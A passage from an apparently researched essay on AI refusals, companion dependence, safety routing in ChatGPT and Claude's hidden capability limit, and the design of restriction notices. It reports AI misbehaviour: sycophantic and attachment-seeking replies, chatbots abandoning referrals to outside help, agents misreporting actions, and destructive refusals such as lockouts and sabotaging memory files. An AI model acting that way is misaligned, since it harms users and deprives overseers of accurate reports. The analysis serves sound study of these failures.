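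Refusals can involve a smaller change of the same kind. U6, whom Tang and colleagues interviewed, was discussing a prayer with ChatGPT when "suddenly the safety model pops up" and said it couldn't break curses. U6 experienced this as someone else joining the conversation. The reply may have come from a different model, since ChatGPT does send some sensitive messages to one. A sudden change of voice may hurt people who are attached to a particular manner of speaking, even when the limit itself is reasonable.

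### People who set their own companion's limits

Some users avoid depending on a company's settings by building companions themselves. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified companion agents. These agents run on general-purpose models, with added features such as long-term memory, timers that wake them while the user is away, and tools for acting on the user's behalf. Nine of the women considered their agent a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience before they began.

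Knowing how the agent worked didn't stop the women from seeing it as someone with choices of its own. P10 had programmed a timer to wake her agent, but when it looked up a school she had once regretted not attending, she thought the agent itself had decided to do so. P6 recognized memory failures as engineering problems but was still hurt when her agent forgot things about her. She told it so, then worked with it on changes to keep this from happening again.

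Other participants responded to breakdowns by using their agents less. P7's agent kept choosing the wrong tools, and after trying many times to fix it, she lost patience and talked more to a different model. When P2's agent stopped expressing itself in the familiar way, she suspected that the underlying model had changed, tried to fix the code, and eventually put the system aside for a while. People who build their own companion don't fully control it if a company supplies the model.

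Only P1 described cutting an agent's permissions after it had done damage. It had modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection, so she made its file access read-only. P6 required her agent to ask before spending money because she wasn't sure the technology was controllable, and P10 hesitated to give hers a camera, partly because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner. These limits applied to particular actions, and none required the agent to become cold or stop talking.

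The women's affection for their agents could also weaken the limits on them. P3 deleted much of her instructions after her agent strongly suggested that they were too controlling. After P9's agent revealed her occupation in a forum post, she relied on it to consult her before sharing things, but nothing in her account shows that software enforced this agreement. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in the code of some open-source agents, where a rule holds only if the model follows a written instruction. The study of these women had only ten participants, all recruited from one social media platform, so it can't show how common any of these responses are.

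### When a companion sets too few limits

The case for limits is that some companions encourage people to depend on them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that claimed to need them. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. When another user's parents objected to her attending a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. These accounts don't establish how common such experiences are.

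An agreeable assistant might also confirm a false belief. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (OECD, 2026), an automatically generated summary, reports that eight lawsuits allege GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It also attributes the model's retirement to the lawsuits, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them. The chatbot's influence may be hard to separate from a person's existing illness.

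VentureBeat reports a similar argument by a critic named Terre, who thought that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. He saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem. But people would also campaign to keep something that had really helped them, so the campaign doesn't show which explanation is right. The broader worry about flattery has better support. Cheng and colleagues' experiments found that agreeable models made people more convinced they were right, though the experiments concerned everyday conflicts, not delusions.

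Dependence complicates the argument for avoiding hurtful refusals. An assistant that never sets a limit spares its user some pain at first, but an outage, an update or a real emergency will eventually interrupt the relationship. The interruption will probably hurt more if she has come to rely on the assistant by then. An early explanation of what the assistant can't do would hurt her less than a first refusal after a year of confiding.

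### Do warmer refusals help?

Ni and Yang propose replacing abrupt refusals with gradual ones. The assistant would explain its safety rules before a crisis arises. When it reached a limit, it would acknowledge the user's distress, say in plain language which rule applied, and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It would also make clear that the limit came from its design, not from anything the user had done.

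Most of these steps seem sensible, but the proposal mixes two kinds of warmth. Some suggested lines, such as "It's okay to feel frustrated", address the user's feelings. Others address the user's relationship with the assistant, which talks about what is "safe for both of us" or ends by saying what they can build on when the user comes back. A grieving person may find the second kind comforting, but it may also give her one more reason to return to the chatbot instead of calling her sister.

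*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) supports this concern. In its experiment, people talked for several weeks to an AI that sought a relationship with them more or less strongly. Stronger relationship-seeking generally made people more attached, including sadder when conversations ended, though the effect peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. Attachment grew even as the conversations became less enjoyable. The experiment varied the AI's general manner, so it doesn't show what a single warm refusal would do.

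Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, found that chatbots can stop recommending outside help and offer their own support instead. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, but the average number of times it did so again after a refusal ranged from almost zero (Claude Opus 5.5) to nearly ten (Gemini 3.7 Flash).

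Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When the user said she would rather keep talking to Claude Opus 5, it answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked whether she was safe, but it no longer suggested that she talk to anyone else. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about her safety in less than 1 percent of its replies. Chatbots asked what was keeping the user from getting outside help in only 2 percent of the replies that urged it. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

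No real people took part, so these results can't show whether persistence helps or whether the chatbots' promises increase attachment. They do show that staying in the conversation and connecting someone to other people are separate tasks. An assistant could be kind to the grieving office worker without promising that it will always be there. It could tell her that losing sleep after a death sounds exhausting, explain what it can't help with, and ask what makes it hard to call her sister.

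Satisfaction ratings taken right after a refusal would be a poor test of this approach, because a user who is becoming dependent may rate a promise of constant company very highly. Better measures would be how distressed the user is later that evening, whether they contact other people, and how much they rely on the assistant a few weeks later.

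## Restricted modes: open and hidden limits on what an assistant will do

Suppose an office worker is writing a report with an AI agent and, halfway through, asks it what to do about a drum of solvent leaking in the company's warehouse. A safety filter flags the question, and a less capable model answers it. She then goes back to the report. If the weaker model is still answering, the next section may be worse than the last, and she has no good way to explain why unless she noticed the switch.

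### Kinds of restricted mode

Restricted modes differ in how much of a conversation they cover. OpenAI's ChatGPT has switched models for a single message and then switched back. In Anthropic's Claude apps, one flagged message can move the conversation to another model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can lose the better model because of something she didn't type.

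The most familiar account-wide restrictions are those for minors. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025). In January 2026, it also began using signals such as how people use their accounts to estimate which users are under 18, and it applies stricter rules to their accounts. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager has to prove their age to have the stricter rules removed.

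Companies can also loosen limits for particular accounts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes programs that give approved security professionals and life science organizations fewer restrictions. Anthropic is also making its filters depend partly on how much it trusts an account. Two people who send the same message may therefore be treated differently without either knowing.

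A company can restrict an assistant by switching to a fallback model, blocking the request, or keeping the same model but making its answer worse. Users can mistake a weakened answer for a real attempt, as they can with partial compliance.

Finally, the limits differ in what users know about them. A company can tell users each time a limit applies, tell them only if they ask, describe the limit in a public document without saying when it applies to them, or say nothing. The table shows four examples.

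| Restricted mode | What it covers | Effect | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sensitive message, September 2025 | One message | Fallback | Which model is active, if she asks |
| Claude Fable, flagged biology request, now | The rest of the conversation, unless she switches back | Fallback | A notice, and a label on the answer |
| Claude Fable, attempt to extract the model's reasoning, now | One request | Block | That the request failed |
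| Claude Fable 5, some AI-development requests, at launch in June 2026 | One request | Weaker answer | Nothing at the time, though a public document described the limit |

### Mode awareness

Aviation researchers have studied what happens when people don't know which state a machine is in. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot could control a descent either by angle or by vertical speed, and pilots used the same knob to set both. Investigators could not establish the cause with certainty. A leading explanation was that the crew meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft would then have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

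A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. Mode awareness is knowing which mode a system is in and what it will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of cockpit automation, argued in 1995 that mode awareness gets harder to maintain as machines become more independent. Simple devices change mode only when someone switches them, but newer autopilots also change mode by themselves, for example when the plane reaches a set altitude. A pilot can then go wrong by doing nothing because she hasn't noticed that she needs to step in.

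Like newer autopilots, AI assistants with restricted modes switch modes automatically, with a filter triggering the change. But pilots train on their aircraft's modes and have a display that shows the current one, while many people who use an assistant don't know it has modes. A pilot can also check the rate of descent on an instrument, whereas a user can't tell from a paragraph which model wrote it or how good it would have been in another mode.

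People in this position can miss a real restriction, suspect one that doesn't exist, or notice a change and misidentify it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a possible case of misidentification. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, many users said that newer models had lost their empathy. The researchers ran three OpenAI models through 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, five times each, and scored 2,100 replies on six measures of psychological safety. Empathy did not change between the models, but the balance between caution and engagement did. Users may have mistaken the extra caution for coldness. The researchers' measure may also have missed what users meant by empathy, and the study compared separate models, not two modes of one assistant.

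Users can become suspicious on little evidence. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wondered whether the company had secretly replaced GPT-5.5 because the model gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. A reply listed routing, an error in the documentation, and a model repeating an outdated date as possible causes.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later that month, users noticed that some replies came from a model they hadn't chosen.

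Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each switch applied to one message. ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked", so users had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it sent their messages to a stricter model. The site also described one user's tests, in which this often happened to harmless emotional or personal messages and to questions about ChatGPT's persona. Critics found the practice patronizing and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

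In an October document, OpenAI (2025) described routing the sensitive parts of a conversation to other models, which it considered better at handling distress. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner might still experience the switch as a restriction.

OpenAI later added labels showing which model had replied. In Diana's (2025) forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, another user quoted the company's help text. According to that text, a note reading "Used GPT-5" would sometimes appear under a reply, and users should rely on this label because ChatGPT can be wrong about which model it is. Users who had followed Turley's earlier advice to ask ChatGPT which model was active might therefore have got a false answer.

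Even with the labels, users did not necessarily know which mode they were in. Another person in the thread complained that on a computer the label appeared only when they moved the pointer over a tiny icon, and that the phone app did not show it at all.

Complaints continued in November 2025, when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments within hours and found most of them sharply critical. Users described choosing GPT-4o and getting answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini" after venting about work or playing out a fight in a fantasy game. Some asked why ChatGPT let them select a model if OpenAI could override the choice, and wanted paying customers to be able to turn the router off. The Decoder notes that the forum's users are more engaged and technically knowledgeable than most ChatGPT users.

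### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public, on 9 June 2026. Filters passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with suspected distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. Users saw a notice each time. Anthropic said at launch that it had made the filters broad so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

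The system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities, also described a hidden limit on some requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective in ways that would "not be visible to the user", for example by modifying the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

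Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could help other developers build powerful AI faster without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also cited national security. For example, it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to get more out of their own chips.

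AI researchers objected within hours, and on 10 June Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limit visible. Its *System Card* (2026), revised the next day, describes the new arrangement, which keeps the limit. In Anthropic's apps, flagged AI-development requests fall back to an Opus model and the user gets a notice. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, flagged requests are blocked with a reason unless they set up a fallback.

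Users had little time to judge the change, because on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model returned with a new cybersecurity filter, which notified users but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5. The 85 percent figure includes both justified and mistaken fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

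### How many requests the limits affected

Accounts of the launch give very different figures for how often Fable's limits applied, mainly because they describe different limits and count different things.

| Limit at launch | Anthropic's estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit on AI development | About 0.03% | All traffic |
| Hidden limit on AI development | Fewer than 0.1% | Organizations in which the affected traffic was concentrated |
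| Visible fallbacks | Less than 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |

The 0.03 percent figure comes from the original system card, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports it correctly. The revised passage gives no figure for the visible version of the limit, which Anthropic expected to flag more harmless requests.

Filters can affect a much larger share of sessions than of requests. Suppose users hold 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and 50 of those sessions contain one flagged request. The filters would then affect 5 percent of sessions but only 0.25 percent of requests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, seems to treat the two shares as the same when he writes that the visible safeguards fire on about 5 percent of queries.

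Some press reports also confuse the limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the hidden limit as a switch to a less capable model, but it worked that way only after the revision. OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* mentions distillation in its account of the hidden limit, but the original system card lists distillation among the visible limits.

The limit applied to only 0.03 percent of traffic, but it could have been a serious obstacle for the few organizations it affected. If all of that traffic came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and each sent an average number of requests, the limit would have applied to 30 percent of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, it would have applied to 3 percent. Anthropic did not publish enough information to show which figure is closer.

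### The argument for disclosure

A person who thinks that Anthropic should have told users about the limit from the start might argue as follows:

1. People rely on an assistant's answers when they decide what to do next.
2. Unless they hear otherwise, they take an answer to be a real attempt at what they asked.
3. A company that secretly weakens the answer therefore misleads them, and they may act on the mistake.
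4. If the company told them, they could check the answer, do the work themselves or get help elsewhere.
5. So it should tell them, unless it has a strong enough reason not to.

The first premise is hard to dispute. If a researcher asks Fable why her new training method isn't working and gets a deliberately weak answer, she might abandon a good idea. Even a curt refusal would be better for her, as with partial compliance.

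The second premise needs qualifying, because experienced users know that assistants make mistakes. But they don't usually expect a company to make an answer worse on purpose. According to Goldman, critics of the hidden limit thought that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell her that it won't.

Mowshowitz objects that every AI company already limits its models in ways users can't see, because training discourages some kinds of answer. This weakens any claim that Anthropic had crossed a line no other company had. But a weakness that appears only when a filter is triggered is harder for users to learn than a constant one, which they can learn from experience, as they learn that a colleague is bad at spreadsheets. Because of this problem, known as mode awareness, the third premise is stronger for hidden modes than for ordinary training.

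The fourth premise holds for an innocent user, although she may not find another model as good. It is more awkward when a company wants to slow someone down, because a rival laboratory that learns about the limit at once can switch to another model without losing time. A company might add that it owes no notice to people who are breaking its terms, but a filter can't reliably tell those people from everyone else, so innocent users would be misled too.

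Anthropic defended the hidden limit on grounds of accuracy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, because each notice reveals something about what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, which meant catching more harmless requests until Anthropic could improve it. A hidden one could be narrower, with "very few false positives". Anthropic concluded that hiding the limit had been the wrong choice, but it did not withdraw this reasoning, and it warned that making the limit visible would mean more false positives for a while.

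This reply is good but incomplete. If, to use invented numbers again, a hidden filter wrongly affects one harmless request in 10,000 and a visible one affects ten, the hidden filter makes fewer mistakes, but each may do far more harm. A user who sees a notice knows what has happened and still gets an answer from a very capable model, while a user who sees no notice could lose weeks.

Mowshowitz adds that a hidden limit also harms people whom the filter never affects. Once they know about it, any odd answer about machine learning could make them suspect sabotage. He would accept a visible switch in ten times as many cases to avoid that. Nobody has measured how widely this worry spread, but the forum thread about GPT-5.5 shows how easily people can suspect a hidden change.

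Anthropic described the limit in the system card, which was more honest than saying nothing, but this gave every user a reason to be suspicious and no way to check. Complete secrecy would have been a worse deception, and it would have prevented suspicion only until someone discovered the limit.

The reply about false positives justifies keeping some details from users, such as exactly what triggered a filter. It is a much weaker reason for hiding that a limit applied, because a user misled by a weak answer mainly needs to know not to rely on it. Whether the drawbacks of telling users are too great depends on how many more harmless requests a visible filter catches than a hidden one, and Anthropic has not published that number for AI-development requests.

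### Anger at the limit and anger at the secrecy

Some critics of the hidden limit raised objections that would also apply to an open one. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while obstructing others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, objected that the limit would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

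Others cared at least partly about not being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled both at losing access and at the "under the table" way it happened. After Anthropic made the limit visible, Mowshowitz mostly considered the matter solved, while Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

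Users of ChatGPT had similarly mixed complaints. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield compares their frustration with the limits to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house. But in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained of "undisclosed" substitution even though the replies carried a label. Perhaps this user, who had explicitly chosen another model, didn't count a label that appeared after the switch as disclosure.

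This suggests a third complaint, that users have no say. Claude's current settings partly address it. Users are still limited, but if a user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until she decides whether to edit her message or send it to a less capable model.

Fable launched with both open and hidden limits, which seems to make it a useful comparison. The hidden limit affected a tiny share of traffic but caused an uproar within hours. The open limits interrupted many more people, who complained mostly about how often the limits triggered. This suggests that secrecy was the main cause of the uproar. But the hidden limit also affected AI researchers, many of whom have large audiences, and protected Anthropic from competitors, so an open limit on the same work might have caused nearly as much anger.

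Evidence from the period after the apology can't settle the question, because Anthropic suspended the model two days later, and when it returned, the broader cybersecurity filter gave people a new reason to complain.

ChatGPT's history suggests the opposite, because users remained angry after OpenAI added labels. But some of them couldn't easily see the labels, and many were also upset about changes to GPT-4o. There is clearer evidence that open limits have drawbacks of their own. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. Axios reports that after Anthropic's September changes, some users could see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity-related interventions per session.

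The two cases show that people object to both limits and secrecy, but not which matters more. Researchers could test this by giving full answers to one group and the same weakened answers to two others, one told of the limit at the time and the other only afterwards. The difference in anger between the full-answer group and the group told at the time would show the effect of an open limit, and the difference between the two weakened-answer groups would show how much secrecy adds.

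## Designing a restricted mode around what users expect

A company that decides to be open about a limit still has to choose when to tell users and what to say. The office worker could learn on the day her company introduces the agent that it doesn't handle staff records, or she could find out when she asks for the section on departures, or after an hour of rewording her request. Researchers have run experiments on what to tell people beforehand, but advice on notices, interrupted work and appeals rests mostly on interviews, individual cases and reasoning.

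### Setting expectations before the limit

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) was an early test of three ways to prepare people for an assistant that makes mistakes. The assistant highlighted sentences in emails that it classified as meeting requests. It was right 50 percent of the time, while people in a pretest had expected about 75 percent. One design showed the 50 percent figure on a gauge, another explained the system with examples, and the third let people choose more or fewer highlights with a slider.

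The first experiment had 150 participants and measured only expectations. People who saw the gauge expected an accuracy of about 68 percent, which was higher than the true figure they had just read. People who didn't see it expected 79 percent.

In the second experiment, 400 people used the assistant to handle 20 emails. Kocielnik and colleagues gave each person one of two versions that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The last two columns show how people rated the assistant's acceptability out of seven, with no preparation and with one of the three designs.

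| Version | False highlights | Missed requests | Accuracy as users saw it | Acceptance, unprepared | Acceptance, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights too much | 8 | 2 | 71% | 6.02 | 5.57 |
| Highlights too little | 2 | 8 | 58% | 4.56 | 5.23 |

Preparing users helped only with the version that disappointed them, which missed meeting requests. For the version that added stray highlights, the difference could be due to chance. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that users minded missed requests more because they then had to schedule the meeting by hand, while they could just ignore a stray highlight. A refusal also leaves users to do the work themselves, so preparing them for refusals might help too.

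The result is less solid than it looks, because it comes from 81 people, only 23 of whom received no preparation. Preparation also had no effect on how well or how quickly people did the task. Of the three designs, the slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, but the researchers fixed each person's version in advance, so moving it apparently changed nothing. If a control that does nothing can make people more accepting, a company shouldn't use acceptance to judge whether it has prepared them well.

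More recently, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave 162 people in the United States one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using it, people who thought they had a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of seven, and people who thought they had a weaker one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the people who thought they had a stronger model were, on average, using weaker ones.

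The description of the model made no difference to the quality of what people produced, but it changed how they worked. When the task was to invent funny phrases from sets of letters, people who expected a strong model sent shorter messages, contributed less themselves, and handed in text closer to the model's wording than people who expected a weak one. An office worker who has heard that her agent is brilliant might likewise be quicker to paste its vague paragraph about staff turnover into her report.

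These results give companies a commercial reason to exaggerate, since the oversold models kept some of their advantage. In contrast, Khadpe and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot better after using it if they had read a metaphor that suggested modest competence. Perhaps a model's name and benchmark scores affect people differently from a metaphor, or perhaps creative tasks leave more room for people to see what they expected. Higher ratings would not justify misdescribing an assistant, because users need an accurate description to plan their work.

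Telling users about specific limits may help them more than general cautions. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared five introductions to a system that judges whether a mark on the skin is melanoma. Each of the 418 UK participants then assessed 15 of its predictions. Several introductions gave examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One of these also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result a great deal, and it was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's trust in each prediction tracked the system's real performance. The cases people saw had considerably more effect on this than the introduction did, and people did not steadily improve over the 15 cases. A company therefore can't rely on a short trial to teach users where the limits are.

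None of these three experiments included a refusal. They support telling people about limits early, but they don't show what the message should say. In the interviews by Tang and colleagues, users and mental health professionals asked for an explanation before anyone confided in an assistant. One professional compared it to a medicine label, which lists side effects as well as uses, and wanted users to know the signs that the tool had stopped helping them.

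For the reporting agent, two sentences might be enough: "This agent drafts the revenue, costs and outlook sections. It does not use staff records, which Human Resources handles." They should appear where the worker assigns the task, because people rarely study introductions. Participants in Kocielnik and colleagues' second experiment looked at the preparation for an average of 15 seconds. The company should also drop any role the agent can't fulfill. Introducing it as a teammate who can help with anything would contradict the two sentences.

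### Less humanlike, or clearer about limits?

Evidence is mixed on whether making an assistant seem less like a person lowers users' expectations. In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries talk to different versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji, an informal and sympathetic manner, and pauses of varying length. People rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but no more intelligent or competent. If that holds for assistants in general, removing the name and the warmth would do little to show users what an assistant can't do. Crolic and colleagues found that customers expected more of a chatbot with a name and a face, but they asked before the conversation started. A plainer design may still be wise for customers who arrive angry.

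Calling the assistant a tool could raise users' expectations. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, people who watched a video presenting language models as tools trusted the models' output more than people who watched one presenting them as companions (4.77 against 4.31). They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who watched no video (5.39 against 4.70). That confidence may be justified, but it prepares them poorly for a refusal.

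Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, come closest to comparing the two approaches directly. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some people saw no label. For others, a banner stayed above the chat throughout:

- One banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." It had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.
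- Another warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot less, thought it less objective and were less keen to return.
- A third added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being, and had similar effects.

The two specific warnings slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reliably change its effect on them. People who saw the warnings remained just as convinced that they were right and were no more willing to make up.

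Clear limits therefore seem more useful than reminders that the assistant is a machine, which most users already know. But the experiment also gives reason to be cautious about relying on labels. If a restricted assistant gives a weakened answer under a banner reading "Some answers may be less complete", users may trust the assistant less in general but still act on that answer. Saying what is missing, or leaving out the weak answer altogether, should be safer. This advice is an inference from the experiment, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested flattery, not restrictions.

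### What the notice should contain

A notice has to appear without the user asking for it. Behrooz and colleagues let people click on any message to see why their chatbot had written it, but some were too absorbed to stop. One said, "I'm just paying attention to the conversation right now." The study was small, but users who don't know anything has changed also have no reason to look for an explanation.

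Users first need to know which task, topic or ability the limit covers. A message like "Some features may be unavailable" makes them test each one. They also need to know who or what imposed the limit, since that determines what they can do about it. The company's software has to record this, because the model that writes the explanation may not have that information.

Many notices leave out whether the user is under suspicion. After his remark about alcohol drew a refusal, U5 told Tang and colleagues that he was no longer sure what the system would do with his information. A sentence such as "An automatic check reacted to the topic, and nobody has reported you" would address that worry, if it is true. If the company has flagged the account, it should say so or leave the subject out. The company should also say where the trigger was, if it can reveal that. Otherwise, a user whose file set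 off the filter may think her own words caused the block and reword them unnecessarily.

The user should then learn what she can still do, which could be working on another section of the report or, if she is in distress, continuing to talk. U1 suggested a "listening mode" in which a person could keep talking although the assistant would no longer answer in its usual voice. The idea is appealing, but the notice would have to make clear whether anyone reads what she writes. Otherwise, she might think she has asked for help.

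Finally, the notice should give the limit's duration or the event that will end it. Without this information, people may keep trying to fix the assistant, as some users of AI companions did in *"Death" of a Chatbot*. Duration can be complicated. In Anthropic's apps, for example, a user who switches back from a weaker model may trigger the filter again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often solves this, but few people would guess that. The notice should also cover charges. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged for biology, but not for others.

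A notice with all of this after every blocked message would be tiresome, and one sentence and a link are usually enough for a single message. The full notice is justified when the limit applies to a whole account or a long piece of work. Interviews and cases support several of these items individually, but the complete list is based only on reasoning.

Sometimes a company can't give the reason for a restriction because a detailed explanation might help an attacker or reveal something about another person. It can still explain the rest and say openly that it is withholding the reason. It should not invent a harmless reason, even though participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were happier with refusals that came with invented reasons.

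A restricted mode is harder to design when admitting that there is a reason for a refusal would reveal the reason. For example, if the agent explains that one colleague left for a competitor and another retired, but declines to discuss a third, the worker can guess that the third departure was sensitive. The agent should give the same reply about every departure, including routine ones, so that a refusal reveals nothing about any of them.

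### "I" or the system

A restriction notice could be written in the assistant's voice ("I can't use staff records") or as an impersonal system message ("Company settings prevent this agent from using staff records"). Experiments on refusal styles varied what the assistant wrote but didn't compare these two voices, so the evidence on which to use comes from interviews.

Participants in Behrooz and colleagues' study readily distinguished the system's messages from the chatbot's replies. In Tang and colleagues' study, participant U1 objected to stock safety language in the assistant's normal replies because it "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". But system messages have drawbacks too. U6 had felt that someone else was joining the conversation and found the messages "corporate".

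The most defensible rule is to word a refusal according to who or what imposed the limit. When the limit comes from a filter, an administrator or a subscription, a system message should report it, because "I" would present someone else's decision as the assistant's. When the model has declined, "I" is accurate enough, as long as the message doesn't include invented feelings. "I won't write that section" describes what happened, while "I'm not comfortable writing that section" encourages the user to soothe the assistant or argue with it.

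A restricted mode could also combine the two voices, with a short system message giving the facts and the assistant then continuing in its familiar manner with whatever it can still do. This might soften the abrupt change that U6 disliked without hiding who made the decision, though none of these studies tested it.

### Stopping an agent partway through a task

A chatbot's refusal leaves the user without an answer, but an agent that refuses halfway through a job may leave her worse off than when she started. Suppose the agent is moving the finance team's files to a new system, and a filter stops it after it has deleted the old copies but before it has checked the new ones. The files might be lost even though nobody intended any harm.

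The agent should therefore stop at a safe point, meaning a state from which a person could either continue the work or undo it. Software engineers have long designed databases on a similar principle, so that either all of the changes in a group take effect or none do. The agent should check permissions before it starts, leave irreversible steps until last, and finish or undo the current step before it halts. But if the current step is itself harmful, the agent should stop immediately, as when it realizes partway through a list that it is sending customers' details to a fraudster.

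The agent should then report what it has done, what it has not done, and anything it is unsure of. The report should draw on a log of the agent's actions, because in some of the incidents Mittal and colleagues describe, agents reported actions they had never taken. Those incidents support checking the report, but the rest of the advice about safe points is based on analogy with other software.

An agent might also do damage on purpose as part of refusing. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, a LessWrong post by hadad (2026), calls this a destructive refusal and gives three examples: an agent locks someone out of their own system, an agent writes memory files to stop other agents from finishing the task, and a safety filter switches to a weaker model while the agent is reading a malicious message, which leaves the user less protected against it. The post accepts that refusals are necessary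 but argues that an agent should only decline or stop, and that the company providing the agent should decide whether to ban an account or call the authorities.

The post's strongest argument is about security. If an agent locks out users it believes are doing something terrible, an attacker can get an innocent user locked out just by planting a file that makes them look guilty. Planted text can also trigger an ordinary refusal, but a user can restart a stopped agent in minutes, whereas the lockout that prompted the post reportedly lasted more than a day.

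hadad imagines a hospital where a false alarm during routine maintenance leads an agent to lock the medical records while doctors are treating patients. Staff might not be able to persuade the agent to unlock them, because developers train models to resist persuasive excuses. hadad adds that real criminals would run their agents in isolated environments where a lockout achieves nothing, so lockouts would mostly harm honest users.

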